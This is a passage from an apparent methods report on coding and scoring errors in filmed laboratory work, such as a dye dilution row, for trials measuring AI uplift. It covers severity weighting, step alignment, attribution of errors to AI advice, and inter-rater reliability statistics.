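The small transfer at 1:12 leaves tube 3 with 440 parts from tube 2 in 940, or 46.8% instead of 50%, so tube 3 is 6.4% too weak. Tube 4 will also be too weak, but the rater records no new error there because the transfer at 1:31 was accurate. If left uncorrected, the mistake at 0:55 would have been worse, giving tube 3 about twice its target concentration. The participant corrected it, so an assay would not detect it.

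### Severity weights and raw counts

Counting errors gives a missing label the same weight as a solution of the wrong concentration. Weighting errors by severity avoids this, but the choice of weights can change which participant scores worst. Boal and colleagues tried linear weights, which rise evenly with severity, and exponential weights, which rise more and more steeply. With three invented participants, linear weights of 1, 2 and 3 give quite different results from exponential weights of 1, 3 and 9.

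| Participant | Level 1 errors | Level 2 errors | Level 3 errors | Raw count | Weights 1, 2, 3 | Weights 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | **7** | 8 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | **19** |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | **10** | 15 |

A scores worst on the raw count, C with linear weights, and B with the steeper ones. The arms of a trial could change order in the same way. If AI prevented many trivial errors but caused a few serious ones, the organisers could find either benefit or harm by changing the weights, so they should fix the weights before anyone knows the results.

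Some evidence supports weighting errors by severity. In Boal and colleagues' study, errors with major consequences were significantly associated with complications, while less severe errors were not. But the finding is fragile, because there were only three errors with major consequences in 30 operations and the team tested many versions of the error score.

Raters also seem to agree less about severity than about what happened. In Mumma and colleagues' study, the average kappa for the frequency and order of failures was 0.71, while the reliability of the severity ratings was 0.56. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the 0.56 is for the average of several experts' ratings, and a single expert's ratings would be less reliable. Mumma and colleagues then multiplied severity by frequency, each on a five-point scale, to get a risk index, which gives a very common but negligible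 failure the same score as a rare but catastrophic one.

Organisers can reduce the disagreement by assigning a severity to each type of error in advance. *Technical skills errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy by expert surgeons* listed minor and major errors separately, and two surgeons who independently rated 37 operations reached an average kappa of 0.91. For the dye row, the list would need separate entries for reusing a tip in the same liquid and for reusing it in a different one.

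Weighting errors has another drawback in a trial that already has an assay. The more closely the weights follow the damage to the tubes, the more the score repeats what the plate reader measures. Raw counts still include near misses, which the assay can't detect.

Even a raw error total can hide a difference between trial arms. Schwab and colleagues used OCHRA in a randomised trial of 3D and 2D screens for keyhole surgery. Two raters who did not know which screen the surgeon had used found 45 errors in the 3D arm and 47 in the 2D arm. But surgeons perforated the gallbladder 6 times with 3D and 15 times with 2D (p = 0.034). This could be a real benefit of 3D, but the team compared five kinds of event. If the screens made no difference, the chance of at least one result this strong in five independent comparisons would still be about 16%.

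An uplift trial should publish the raw error count for each arm, broken down by mode, severity and recovery, alongside any weighted score, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

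## Deciding what counts as a deviation when participants choose their own protocol

Surgical error coding relies on an agreed procedure, and the OCHRA rater and the filmed surgeon have learned much the same list of steps. Organisers of uplift trials often provide no such list, because finding a workable method is part of the test. Hong and colleagues gave participants only goals, and Romero-Severson and colleagues let their internet group piece together a protocol from journal articles, suppliers' instructions and blogs. A participant who has never seen the technicians' reference protocol for the dye row could depart from it at most steps and still do good work.

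Whether an action is a mistake depends on the instructions. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, give the example of pouring water into a bowl, which is a mistake if the recipe says to pour it into a different bowl containing oats. Their AI system checks video of people cooking against a written recipe. When a trial supplies only a goal, the organisers have to decide what to compare participants' actions with instead.

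### Three possible references

Raters could compare the video with an expert protocol and its tolerances, with the participant's own written plan, or with the instructions from an AI model or web page. These standards can conflict. Suppose a chatbot tells a participant to transfer 500 µL from each tube to the next, mixing each tube with ten strokes and using the same tip for every transfer. The participant plans to change tips for each transfer, having read that used tips carry liquid over, and to mix with only three strokes to save time.

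| What the participant does | Expert protocol | Participant's plan | Chatbot's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes tube 1 three times | Deviation (at least five) | Match | Deviation (ten) |
| Fits a fresh tip before tube 2 | Match | Match | Deviation (same tip) |
| Delivers 450 µL to tube 3 because of an air bubble | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation |
| Mixes tube 4 ten times | Match | Deviation (three) | Match |
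| Forgets to change the tip before tube 5 | Deviation | Deviation | Match |

The expert protocol is the best basis for comparing the arms because it is the same for everyone, but the participant's plan helps show what they were trying to do, which the expert protocol can't show alone. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) draws on a distinction from psychology between slips, which are failures to carry out a plan, and mistakes, which are in the plan itself. The air bubble is a slip, but the three strokes in tube 1 come from a poor plan, so more practice with a pipette would not prevent them.

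A plan is a poor standard by itself, however, because someone who plans to use one tip for the whole row, and does so, has no deviations. Faulty written protocols are common enough that *LabCompiler* (2026), which presents software for turning protocols into laboratory workflows, includes a test on naturally occurring errors in protocols by participants in iGEM, a student synthetic biology competition.

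Plans also vary in detail. Suppose a participant in the AI arm has a chatbot write a plan with 40 specific instructions, while someone in the internet arm writes down ten. If both deviate from one instruction in ten, the first has four deviations and the second has one. Organisers who score participants against their plans should collect the plans before the work starts and report deviations per instruction.

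The chatbot's instruction is no fairer as a standard, because it may be wrong. But once raters have established that there was an error, the instruction can help them trace where the error came from.

### Aligning the steps

After a participant skips a step, every later step is one place out, so comparing two lists line by line exaggerates the difference. Step alignment avoids this by finding the cheapest set of edits that turns the reference into what the participant did. The dye task can be condensed into six steps:

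- A: set the pipette to 500 µL
- B: label the tubes
- C: add the water
- D: transfer and mix the dye down the row
- E: reset the pipette to 200 µL
- F: load the plate

Suppose a participant's chosen protocol has the steps A B C D E F, and the film shows A C B D F. Comparing the two line by line gives four mismatches. Aligning them, and counting each omission, insertion, substitution or swap of neighbouring steps as one deviation, gives two, because B and C were swapped and E was omitted.

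| Reference | Observed | Edit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | None | 0 |
| B C | C B | Swap | 1 |
| D | D | None | 0 |
| E | – | Omission | 1 |
| F | F | None | 0 |

No alignment uses fewer edits. The observed list is one step shorter than the reference, so any alignment needs at least one omission, and no single omission turns the reference into A C B D F.

The total depends on which edits the organisers allow. Business analysts use a similar method, called conformance checking, to compare records of work with a model of how it should go. As *Impact of Threshold Setting for Event Log Repair on Conformance Checking* explains, each move in the comparison either matches a step in both, passes over a step found only in the model, or passes over one found only in the record. No move swaps steps, so a misplaced step needs two unmatched moves. If each unmatched move adds 1 to the total, the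 same participant would score 3.

A rater has to decide which step each action belongs to before anyone can calculate a distance. Feldman and colleagues treat a botched action as an attempt at the step, so pouring water into the wrong bowl is not an omission. They also wait until the end of the video before recording an omission, because the person may still go back to a skipped step, such as labelling the tubes after adding the water.

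Alignment also doesn't measure how well someone did a step. Loginova and Keller match four of their five error types to edits (deletion, insertion, substitution and transposition). The fifth, wrong execution, is a step done in the right place but badly. An air bubble in step D leaves the distance at zero, so raters still need the error modes from surgery.

### Which steps have to come first

Swapping B and C in the example did no harm, because tubes of plain water are interchangeable and participants can label them any time before adding the first dye. The only steps the technicians' list allowed participants to swap were labelling and setting the pipette, which was stricter than the chemistry requires.

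Organisers can allow for harmless reordering by replacing the list with a graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means the first must come before the second. The dye task needs arrows from A to C, C to D, D to E, and E to F, plus one from B to D. Three orders satisfy it: B A C D E F, A B C D E F and A C B D E F. The rater compares the video with all three and keeps the smallest distance. For the participant who did A C B D F, the distance is 1 because they omitted the reset (E).

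The technicians should be able to explain what would go wrong if someone reversed each arrow. Otherwise the graph will contain their habits as well as the real constraints. Building it from what participants usually do would be worse. *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration* describes using an algorithm to derive a flexible model of hospital care, with choices, parallel steps and loops, from records of that care. In a trial of novices, the same approach could count a common mistake, such as forgetting to change tips, as correct.

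Steps also differ in how much the result depends on them. Skipping the labels and skipping the reset both count as 1, but a tidy participant may never need the labels, whereas without the reset, 500 µL would overflow a well in a standard 96-well plate. The technicians could reflect this difference by giving labelling a weight of 1 and the reset a weight of 3, for example.

Existing severity weights may not suit laboratory work. Loginova and Keller rate an error by which part of the step it affects. The wrong object counts as high impact, the wrong tool or place as medium, and the wrong quantity as low, but in a dilution the quantity determines the result. Organisers can often calculate weights for their own task. For example, a mistaken transfer of 450 µL into tube 1 spoils the whole row, while the same mistake at tube 5 spoils only that tube. Where organisers can't calculate the effect,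 technicians can introduce an error into one step at a time and run the assay to measure it.

### Valid alternatives and useful improvisation

A graph can allow for a different order of steps but not a different method. If a participant makes every tube directly from the stock bottle, the water volume, dye volume and dye source all differ from the reference for tubes 2 to 5. That participant has 12 deviations even though the row of tubes passes, while a participant with one air bubble has a single deviation and fails.

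The remedy is to write a separate reference for each workable method. Before the trial, technicians can ask several chatbots and search engines how to make the row, try out the answers, and set tolerances for each method that works. If they collected methods only from websites, the AI arm would seem to deviate more whenever chatbots recommended a different but equally good method. The direct method needs its own tolerances because tube 5 takes only 31.25 µL of dye, so an error of 2 µL, which is trivial in a 500 µL transfer, puts the tube about 6% off target. Raters then compare each film with the closest reference.

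Some participants will still do something nobody foresaw. A panel that doesn't know the participant's trial arm or assay result can then apply a test like the following. Loginova and Keller ask whether the deviation, if uncorrected, would plausibly change the outcome, undermine a later step or leave the work in a wrong intermediate state.

Many recorded "mistakes" fail this test. Loginova and Keller sampled 25 videos from each of four datasets of people cooking, assembling things and doing similar tasks, all with at least one labelled mistake. Their annotators judged 51%, 65%, 72% and 74% of the labelled deviations in the four datasets to be consequential, and the rest to be acceptable ways of doing the task. People staged many of these mistakes for the camera, so we can't use the percentages to predict how novices would behave, but they show how much a plain count of deviations can overstate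 error.

Raters also need codes for useful actions that no protocol lists. If a participant sees a bubble, returns the liquid and draws it up again, a simple alignment penalizes this as an insertion. Feldman and colleagues label such an action a correction and do not count it as a new mistake. *Process-Oriented Feedback through Process Mining for Surgical Procedures in Medical Training*, a study of filmed catheter placement, had no such codes. The researchers tagged only actions in their reference model and acknowledge that this left out undone steps, unexpected checks and signs of hesitation.

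A good repair can also make later steps look wrong. Suppose a participant spoils tube 3, remakes it in a spare tube and takes the liquid for tube 4 from the spare. The spare is now the right tube to use, but a scorer comparing this step with the original plan would mark it wrong. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *PROVIA* that after an error, an AI system that watches for mistakes has to judge each later step against what the person actually did.

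Other researchers carry errors forward. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026), a test of AI models' understanding of filmed errors, labels an action as a wrong-order error if an earlier ordering mistake made it incorrect. *Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), a study of household products, goes further and counts every step after an error as wrong. This rule may suit a desk organiser whose shelves won't fit unless the sides are in place. In the dye row, however, a participant who forgot the labels would score zero for nine steps, even if they did eight of them perfectly. The arrows in the graph are a better guide to which later steps an error can affect.

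### Bad advice or bad execution

Once raters have found an error, the organisers may want to know whether the AI caused it. This requires judging whether the AI's instruction was right and whether the participant followed it.

| | Participant followed it | Participant did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction right** | Faithful execution: told to mix five times, mixes five times | Failure to follow good advice: told to mix five times, mixes three times |
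| **Instruction wrong** | Bad advice: told to keep the same tip, keeps it | Successful correction, if the alternative is sound: told to keep the same tip, changes it |

The four cells suggest different remedies. Suppose an AI arm receives 100 instructions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and participants follow three-quarters of each kind. If every departure from good advice is an error and every departure from bad advice is a successful correction, participants make 35 errors, 20 by ignoring good advice and 15 by following bad advice. A model that was always right would reduce the total to 25 if participants still followed three-quarters of its instructions. If they instead followed every instruction from the existing model, they would make 20 errors, so in this invented case better execution would help more than a better model.

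Researchers who study decisions made with AI advice use similar categories. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. In 20 of the 22 such studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people made their own decision first and could revise it after seeing the advice. The first decision matters because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, someone who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer alone.

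Laboratory participants often ask for advice before they have decided what to do, so "followed" can mean only that the action matched the instruction. A participant who mixes five times after a chatbot recommends it might have done so anyway. Comparing the trial arms gives an estimate of the overall effect. If 70% of participants in the internet arm and 90% in the AI arm mix enough, AI access accounts for about 20 percentage points, apart from chance, though nobody can tell which individuals it helped.

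To fill in the table, organisers need the full text of every prompt and answer, any images, the name of the model, and the times when each answer appeared and each action began, all on the same clock. The relevant instruction is normally the last one about that step that the participant saw before acting. A correct answer that arrives after the mistake counts as part of the recovery. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, recommends saving time stamps and calibration records during the work instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

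The internet arm needs equivalent records, including saved copies of the web pages and the playback position of videos. A log of active windows, like the one in Hong and colleagues' trial, can show that a video was open but not which part the participant watched. If one arm has better advice records than the other, organisers shouldn't compare the arms on the share of errors due to bad advice.

Missing, vague and conflicting advice don't fit the table, so coders need a separate label for each. A chatbot may give no instruction about tips, or a vague one such as "mix well". Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could also use several models at once, and the answers may have conflicted. A technician should judge the advice without seeing the video, since knowing that the tube came out wrong makes the advice look worse. The technician should also check the participant's question. If the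 participant misread the dial and reported the wrong volume, a sensible answer may be wrong for the actual volume.

### The red button that did not exist

Advice can also be impossible to follow. In the early sessions at Los Alamos, the version of ChatGPT that handled video, sound and text frequently told volunteers to press a red button that did not exist. Romero-Severson and colleagues call this the "red-button" problem and report that invented details about equipment caused substantial confusion. The problem seemed to disappear in the pilot itself, where participants typed their questions to o1 and could use its deep research mode.

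A volunteer who can't find the button has not followed the instruction, but has not successfully corrected it either. Coders therefore need another label, "could not be followed", and can measure from the film how long the volunteer searched. If the volunteer gives up and presses some other button, a rater who saw only the film would record a wrong-object error and might blame poor skill. With the chat log, the rater could trace the error to the advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not report how often this happened or what volunteers did next.

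The person judging the advice also has to know the equipment. An instruction to press a red button may be correct for one manufacturer's machine but useless for another's. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific operating instructions for common biology equipment to limit misuse. To estimate what this would achieve, organisers would need to know how often people follow such instructions successfully.

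### Filmed studies of people guided by AI

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) filmed 12 people making tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applying a tourniquet. Each person did each task three times, once with only a goal, once with paper instructions, and once with an AI assistant in an augmented-reality headset. This produced 144 sessions.

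Two trained annotators marked whether the task succeeded, when each step began and ended, which steps were out of order, and what went wrong within a step. Bellos and colleagues separate critical errors, which make it impossible to finish without starting again, from errors within a step. They class errors within a step as wrong action (stirring instead of folding), wrong object (salt instead of sugar), wrong state (overbeaten eggs) or other.

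| First attempt at a task | Success | Step error rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20% | 38.8% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18.4% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16.4% | 187 seconds |

People using the AI assistant had a far higher success rate than those using paper instructions, but almost the same error rate. The errors made with paper instructions may have been more serious, which an unweighted rate would not show. The groups seem to have been small, since a reported success rate of 28.57% fits two successes in seven or four in fourteen.

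The annotators judged the order of steps against one standard recipe, even for people who had received only a goal. Some of the apparent errors in that group may therefore have been reasonable ways of making tea. An uplift trial that scored everyone against a single expert protocol would have the same problem.

Bellos and colleagues also define a measure of the advice, the share of the AI's instructions that fit the step the person was on, but report no result for it. Even a reported result could not fill in the two-by-two table, because an instruction can fit the current step and still be wrong.

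Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at faulty guidance more directly in *Generative Tutorial*. They gave 24 people a headset for four household tasks, such as arranging flowers and making mochi, a rice-dough sweet. In half the trials, AI generated pictures and videos showing each step in the person's own surroundings. In the other half, people followed material prepared in advance. Two raters who did not know the condition scored each step from a checklist. Average quality was 93 out of 100 with the AI guidance and 87 with the prepared material.

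Participants reported wrong, impossible, outdated or mismatched guidance in 26 of 48 AI trials and 21 of 48 trials with prepared material, a difference that was not statistically significant. An uplift trial should therefore check the advice in its internet arm too. In one mochi trial, the text and narration specified four balls of dough, but the AI's video showed five. Some participants couldn't tell whether a mismatch was the AI's error or their own, which limits what organisers can learn by asking them. Wu and colleagues collected these complaints separately from the checklist scores and do not report how many failed steps followed faulty guidance.

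Padma Reddy and colleagues came closer to tracing problems to their source. They filmed the hands and phone screens of seven blind people who used AI tools to assemble or operate four household products. Three researchers labelled each slow period or request for help with its likely causes, such as invented details or a part whose label didn't match its description. Participants spent 20% to 30% of their time asking the AI again for clarification, often because it kept describing what things looked like. The researchers attributed lost time, rather than errors, to the AI, but organisers could apply the same method to each error in a dye row.

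One of the seven, a former carpenter, completed three of the four steps in assembling a desk organiser without help, while the other six completed none. Padma Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the carpenter's experience with similar parts, which made up for inadequate instructions. The carpenter had no such advantage when setting a timer and an alarm clock. Novices in an uplift trial may rarely have the experience to correct bad advice.

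## How far raters agree, and how many are needed

Raters must judge whether a participant made an error, corrected one or followed bad advice, and two raters may judge the same video differently. Unless organisers measure how often raters disagree, nobody can tell how much of a score depends on the participant and how much on the rater.

### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of judgements on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters look for errors in the same 100 steps of filmed dye work.

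| | Rater B marks an error | Rater B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A marks an error** | 10 | 5 |
| **Rater A marks none** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 steps, or 90%. But most steps contain no error, so two people who each marked 15 steps at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, of the steps, and both would pass 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, which makes 74.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

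κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

The verbal labels for kappa don't help much. A kappa of 0.61 is "substantial" on the scale used in *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* but only "moderate" on the one in *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion*, which describes a method for analysing rugby footage. The counts are more informative. At least one rater marked an error in 20 steps, and both did in 10 of those, so the matched agreement that Boal and colleagues used would be 50%.

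Kappa also falls when errors are rare. If both raters mark the same 2 of 100 steps as errors, each marks 5 others alone, and neither marks the remaining 88, they still agree on 90% of steps, but kappa drops to 0.23. Three observers in *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems* had this problem, with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.21. Some researchers use a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence, as in *Development of a Classification System for Live Surgical Feedback*. For two raters and a yes-or-no code, the adjusted figure is twice the proportion of agreement minus one. It would be 0.80 in both examples, although the raters shared ten errors in one and two in the other. Organisers should publish the four counts alongside whichever kappa they choose.

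For counts and total scores, a one-point disagreement matters less than a ten-point one, but ordinary kappa treats them the same. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the size of the disagreement into account. It is the variance between performances divided by the total variance, which also includes differences between raters and leftover error. *Who is placed, heard, and seen?*, a study of school music groups, follows the usual practice of using kappa for categories of event and the ICC for how often events occurred. For a single item with ordered levels, such as pipette handling from 1 to 5, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

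The ICC has two main versions, consistency and absolute agreement. If one rater always gives 2 points less than another, the consistency ICC is 1 because they rank everyone identically, but the absolute-agreement ICC is lower. *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* reports a consistency ICC of 0.74 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.58 for surgeons' ratings of how trainees used assistants, so some surgeons were stricter than others. Consistency is enough when the same raters score every film in both arms, because strictness then cancels out of the comparison, but absolute agreement is needed when each film goes to one of several raters.

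An ICC also depends on how much the participants differ. Suppose rating error has a variance of 4. If true scores have a variance of 9, the ICC is 9/13, or 0.69. Among novices who are more alike, with a true-score variance of 3, the ICC would be 3/7, or 0.43, with the same rating error. Reliability figures from studies that mix beginners and experts are therefore too optimistic for an uplift trial.

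### Did they see the same event?

The 100-step table works because both raters judged the same list of steps. Raters who mark errors freely on a timeline produce two lists of times, and someone has to decide which entries refer to the same event. Suppose two raters code the four-error clip from the dye row.

| Error | Rater A | Rater B | Match within 2 seconds? | Match within 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
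| Mixes tube 1 only three times | 0:14 | 0:21 | No | Yes |
| Reuses the tip | 0:22 | 0:23 | Yes | Yes |
| Draws from the wrong tube | 0:55 | 0:55 | Yes | Yes |
| Draws up an air bubble | 1:12 | – | No | No |

Rater A marked the start of the mixing and rater B marked the end. With a 2-second window, their entries count as five events, two of them shared, which is 40% agreement. With a 10-second window, they count as four events, three of them shared, which is 75% agreement. The wider window is safe only if the two entries must also be for the same error. Otherwise, it could pair rater B's mixing error at 0:21 with rater A's reused tip at 0:22.

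In *Support System for the Assessment and Intervention During the Manual Material Handling*, a study of workers lifting boxes, kappa for codes describing the elbows rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when the window widened from half a second to one and a half seconds. Comparing the codes moment by moment instead of event by event gave a kappa of 0.92 to 0.93 on the same films. Long stretches without change count heavily in the moment-by-moment figure, and brief disagreements barely affect it. The gap was wider in *The preschool classroom linguistic environment*, where average kappas for matched events were 0.66 and 0.53, while the ICCs for the total duration of each category were above 0.97.

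Raters may also divide events differently. In *Understanding Emotion-Related Processes in Classroom Activities Through Functional Measurements*, one judge sometimes saw two events where the other saw one. The reported kappa of 0.71 covers only events that overlapped in time, so it leaves out events that only one judge noticed.

Organisers should fix the matching rule before they see any results, because a rule chosen afterwards can make agreement look better than it is. The calf researchers dropped all events shorter than 16 seconds, partly because that cut-off gave the highest kappa, which had been 0.126 before. *Does proper flossing performance translate into effective plaque removal?* gives an example of an explicit rule, in which two codes matched if they overlapped by at least 85% and began within 0.96 seconds of each other.

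Most errors in the dye row don't need a time window. The change of tip before tube 2, for example, comes at a fixed point in the protocol, so raters can mark it as done, not done or not visible, and the organisers can compare their answers directly. Listing such steps also lets the organisers count those where neither rater marked an error, a number that kappa requires and a timeline doesn't naturally provide. Errors that can happen at any time, such as spills, still need a window.

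### Agreement in published studies

Chevallay, Liot and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, collected three sets of ratings for 42 gallbladder removals by 15 trainees. The supervising surgeon scored each operation when it ended, and two other surgeons later scored the video without knowing who had operated. The ICC for the 27 items ranged from 0.45 to 0.83. Agreement was lowest on the OSATS items for knowledge of instruments and knowledge of the procedure. Chevallay and colleagues suspect that these were hard to judge from silent video and suggest leaving them out of video rating. This is another reason to drop knowledge of the procedure from a bench scale and to be wary of the instruments item.

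The paper describes these ICCs both as single-rater figures and as figures for the average of three ratings. If they are averages, the range for a single rater would be only 0.21 to 0.62. One video rater gave higher OSATS scores than the other (4.26 against 3.75 out of 5) but lower scores for the trainee's ability to work unsupervised (4.63 against 5.56 out of 7), so a single correction for strictness would not have removed both differences.

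In *Improving assessment of procedural skills in health sciences education* (Garcia-Ros, Ruescas-Nicolau and colleagues, 2024), lecturers used a physiotherapy rubric to independently score nine filmed manoeuvres on five criteria, each from 0 to 3. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.44 for the criteria, but the ICC for the total score was 0.94.

Lecturers can disagree on single criteria, giving a low kappa, and still agree closely enough on the total for an ICC of 0.94. Suppose one lecturer gives 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2, and another gives 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. They disagree on two of the five criteria, yet both totals are 10. Unweighted kappa also counts a 2 against a 3 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 3, whereas the ICC penalises it only slightly. The paper doesn't state which form of ICC it used, so the 0.94 may be the reliability of an average over several lecturers.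 If it were the average of five, one lecturer's reliability would be about 0.77. With only nine films, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.99. The total might be good enough to compare two arms, but the rubric doesn't reliably show which criterion a particular person failed.

Kappa and the ICC have much closer values when they are calculated from the same scores and kappa is weighted to give partial credit for near misses. In *Validation of a surgical workspace scale during robot‐assisted surgery*, eight surgeons rated 31 videos on one scale, and their ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.75 and an ICC of 0.76.

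Written criteria seem to help raters agree. In *Reliability of a Novel Grid-Based Dental Rubric as an Effective Assessment Tool*, Bains, Hirkani and colleagues (2026) had four examiners mark cavities that 36 students had cut in model teeth. Two used a rubric and reached an ICC of 0.53. The other two gave an overall mark at a glance, as many dental schools do, and reached 0.13. Bains and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric pair may just have been better examiners, since different people used each method. The examiners also rated finished teeth, which hold still and can be measured, so agreement may be harder to reach on video of moving hands.

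All four examiners marked the same teeth again a week later. Those using the rubric agreed with their own earlier marks at 0.57 and 0.60, barely better than they agreed with each other. Most of their disagreement therefore probably came from each examiner's own inconsistency, which discussing the criteria might not fix.

Raters can also agree well on the total number of errors but poorly on one type. In *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, two surgeons counted 267 and 278 errors in 25 operations, with an ICC of 0.92 for their averaged counts, equivalent to about 0.85 for one surgeon. For suturing, the ICC was only 0.11 even though they counted 6 and 7 errors, apparently because they found most of those errors in different operations. They also disagreed about causes. For errors in grasping tissue, one surgeon most often blamed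 excessive force and the other blamed the angle of the instrument. An uplift trial that reports procedural and handling errors separately needs a reliability figure for each.

Some raters don't try very hard. The study of independence-scaled assessment excluded a surgeon who had given identical scores on every item in four of nine forms. None of the remaining raters had done this on more than two. The researchers had anticipated the problem and promised a box of wine worth about $85 to everyone who finished the assessments, which they expected to take two and a half hours. Raters can honestly give identical scores when a performance is uniformly bad, so a trial should set its rule for excluding raters in advance and apply it before anyone knows the results.

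### What unreliable scores cost

Random rating error leaves the average gap between the arms unchanged but spreads the individual scores more widely. Trial designers usually divide the gap by the standard deviation of the scores to get a standardised difference, so rating error makes this difference smaller. If one rater's reliability is 0.60, a true standardised difference of 0.50 shrinks to 0.50 × √0.60, or about 0.39. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the standardised difference, so it increases by about two-thirds (a factor of 1/0.60).

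Averaging several ratings of each film recovers some of the loss. If one rater's reliability is 0.60, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as 0.60*k* / (1 + 0.60(*k* − 1)). The sample sizes below would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Raters per film | Reliability | Difference in the scores | Participants per arm | Ratings in all |
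|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.39 | 105 | 210 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.43 | 84 | 336 |
| Three | 0.82 | 0.45 | 77 | 462 |
| Perfect measurement | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 | – |

Adding a second rater means the trial needs 42 fewer participants but 126 more ratings. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, although much of that was presumably fixed. If an extra participant costs a fifth of the average, about $2,500, and a rating takes 3.7 hours at $100 an hour, the second rater costs about $47,000 and saves about $104,000. A third rater costs another $47,000 but reduces the number of participants by only 14 more, which saves about $35,000. Under these assumptions, using two raters costs the least overall.

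Adding raters can't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for brisk, confident movement. The table also assumes that each participant provides one film and that the film represents them fairly.

### Raters, tasks and occasions

Generalizability theory drops that assumption. It divides the variation in scores into parts due to the person, the task, the occasion and the rater, and then predicts how reliable a different design would be. Suppose an analysis of dye-row scores produced these shares:

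| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| General bench skill | 20% |
| Skill at dye dilutions in particular | 15% |
| Differences between one row and the next by the same person | 25% |
| Differences between raters, and their inconsistency | 40% |

Two raters watching the same film would have a reliability of 0.60, because the first three sources all affect what is on the film. But the reliability is only 0.35 when the score is used to measure how good the person is at dye dilutions rather than how well one row went.

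With time for two ratings per participant, the organisers could have two raters score the same row, which halves the rater's share of the variance and gives a reliability of 35 / (35 + 25 + 20), or 0.44. For the same rating time, they could film two rows and have a different rater score each. This halves both the rater's share and the variation between rows, raising the reliability to 35 / (35 + 12.5 + 20), or 0.52. For general bench skill, however, even an unlimited number of dye rows could not raise the reliability above 20/35, or 0.57, without a second task.

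These percentages are invented. To estimate the real ones, organisers would need a pilot in which several raters all score the same people performing more than one task on more than one day. Novices also improve between days, so the analysis has to separate the general rise in scores from each person's day-to-day variation.

### Training, calibration and drift

Raters usually train on film from outside the study. The two surgeons who counted errors in hernia repairs first discussed five other operations together. Garcia-Ros and colleagues trained lecturers in three working sessions on films of earlier students, then tested them on nine different films. Testing on new films matters because raters can learn the agreed answers for the films they trained on.

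The box-lifting study used a stricter test. A safety technician who had not helped to write the codes trained for nine hours, then coded 84 lifts alone. The researchers compared her or his codes with those agreed on by two of the instrument's developers. Event-based kappas ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on the part of the body, and the lowest used the half-second window. In an earlier pilot, two trained observers had reached 0.39 to 0.75. The team had since cut the number of categories and rewritten the definitions, so training can't explain all of the improvement. The agreement with the developers shows that an outsider can learn the codes from the manual, which is necessary if a trial is to hire raters.

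Calibration clips should include borderline cases. Boal and colleagues found it hardest to agree on thresholds, for example when a surgeon pulls tissue to the ideal tension but causes slight bleeding that needs attention. One rater records a minor error where another sees good technique. At the bench, a technician may touch the pipette tip to the wall of a tube to release the last drop. A rater who knows the technique will accept this, but another may record that the liquid was delivered to the wrong place. The organisers should decide how to score such cases, add them to the codebook and test the raters again.

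Clips can also show raters what the two ends of a rating scale look like. In the study of independence-scaled assessment, raters watched two minutes of a novice and two minutes of a consultant surgeon before they began scoring. In a trial of novices, an expert clip could cause a floor effect, with most scores bunched at the bottom of the scale, so the upper example should come from a good beginner.

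Raters may also become stricter or more lenient as they work, which researchers call drift. One of Bains and colleagues' examiners, who marked at a glance, scored the same teeth 1.14 points lower out of 20 a week later. If that examiner had marked one arm of a trial in the first week and the other in the second, drift alone would have made the arms differ by nearly 6 percentage points. Scoring the videos in random order prevents this, because drift then affects both arms about equally.

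Random order doesn't reveal drift, though, and drift still adds noise. In the flossing study, the researchers checked each code's consistency before the video analysis and again halfway through. Kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.86 for flossing technique and rose for the other two codes. Such a check can miss a slow change of standard if both viewings are close together. Organisers can detect a slow change by adding a few films from the first week to later batches under new code numbers.

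### Experts, crowds and settling disagreements

Experienced technicians are scarce, and recruiting many untrained raters online would be cheaper. Boal and colleagues doubt that such raters could code surgical errors in detail, because doing so requires understanding the gestures. Laboratory scoring can probably be divided more easily between untrained and experienced raters. Almost anyone can learn to see whether a participant changed the pipette tip or count how many times they mixed, but judging plunger control or the severity of an error takes experience. Videos of sensitive techniques shouldn't be sent to online crowds for any kind of scoring.

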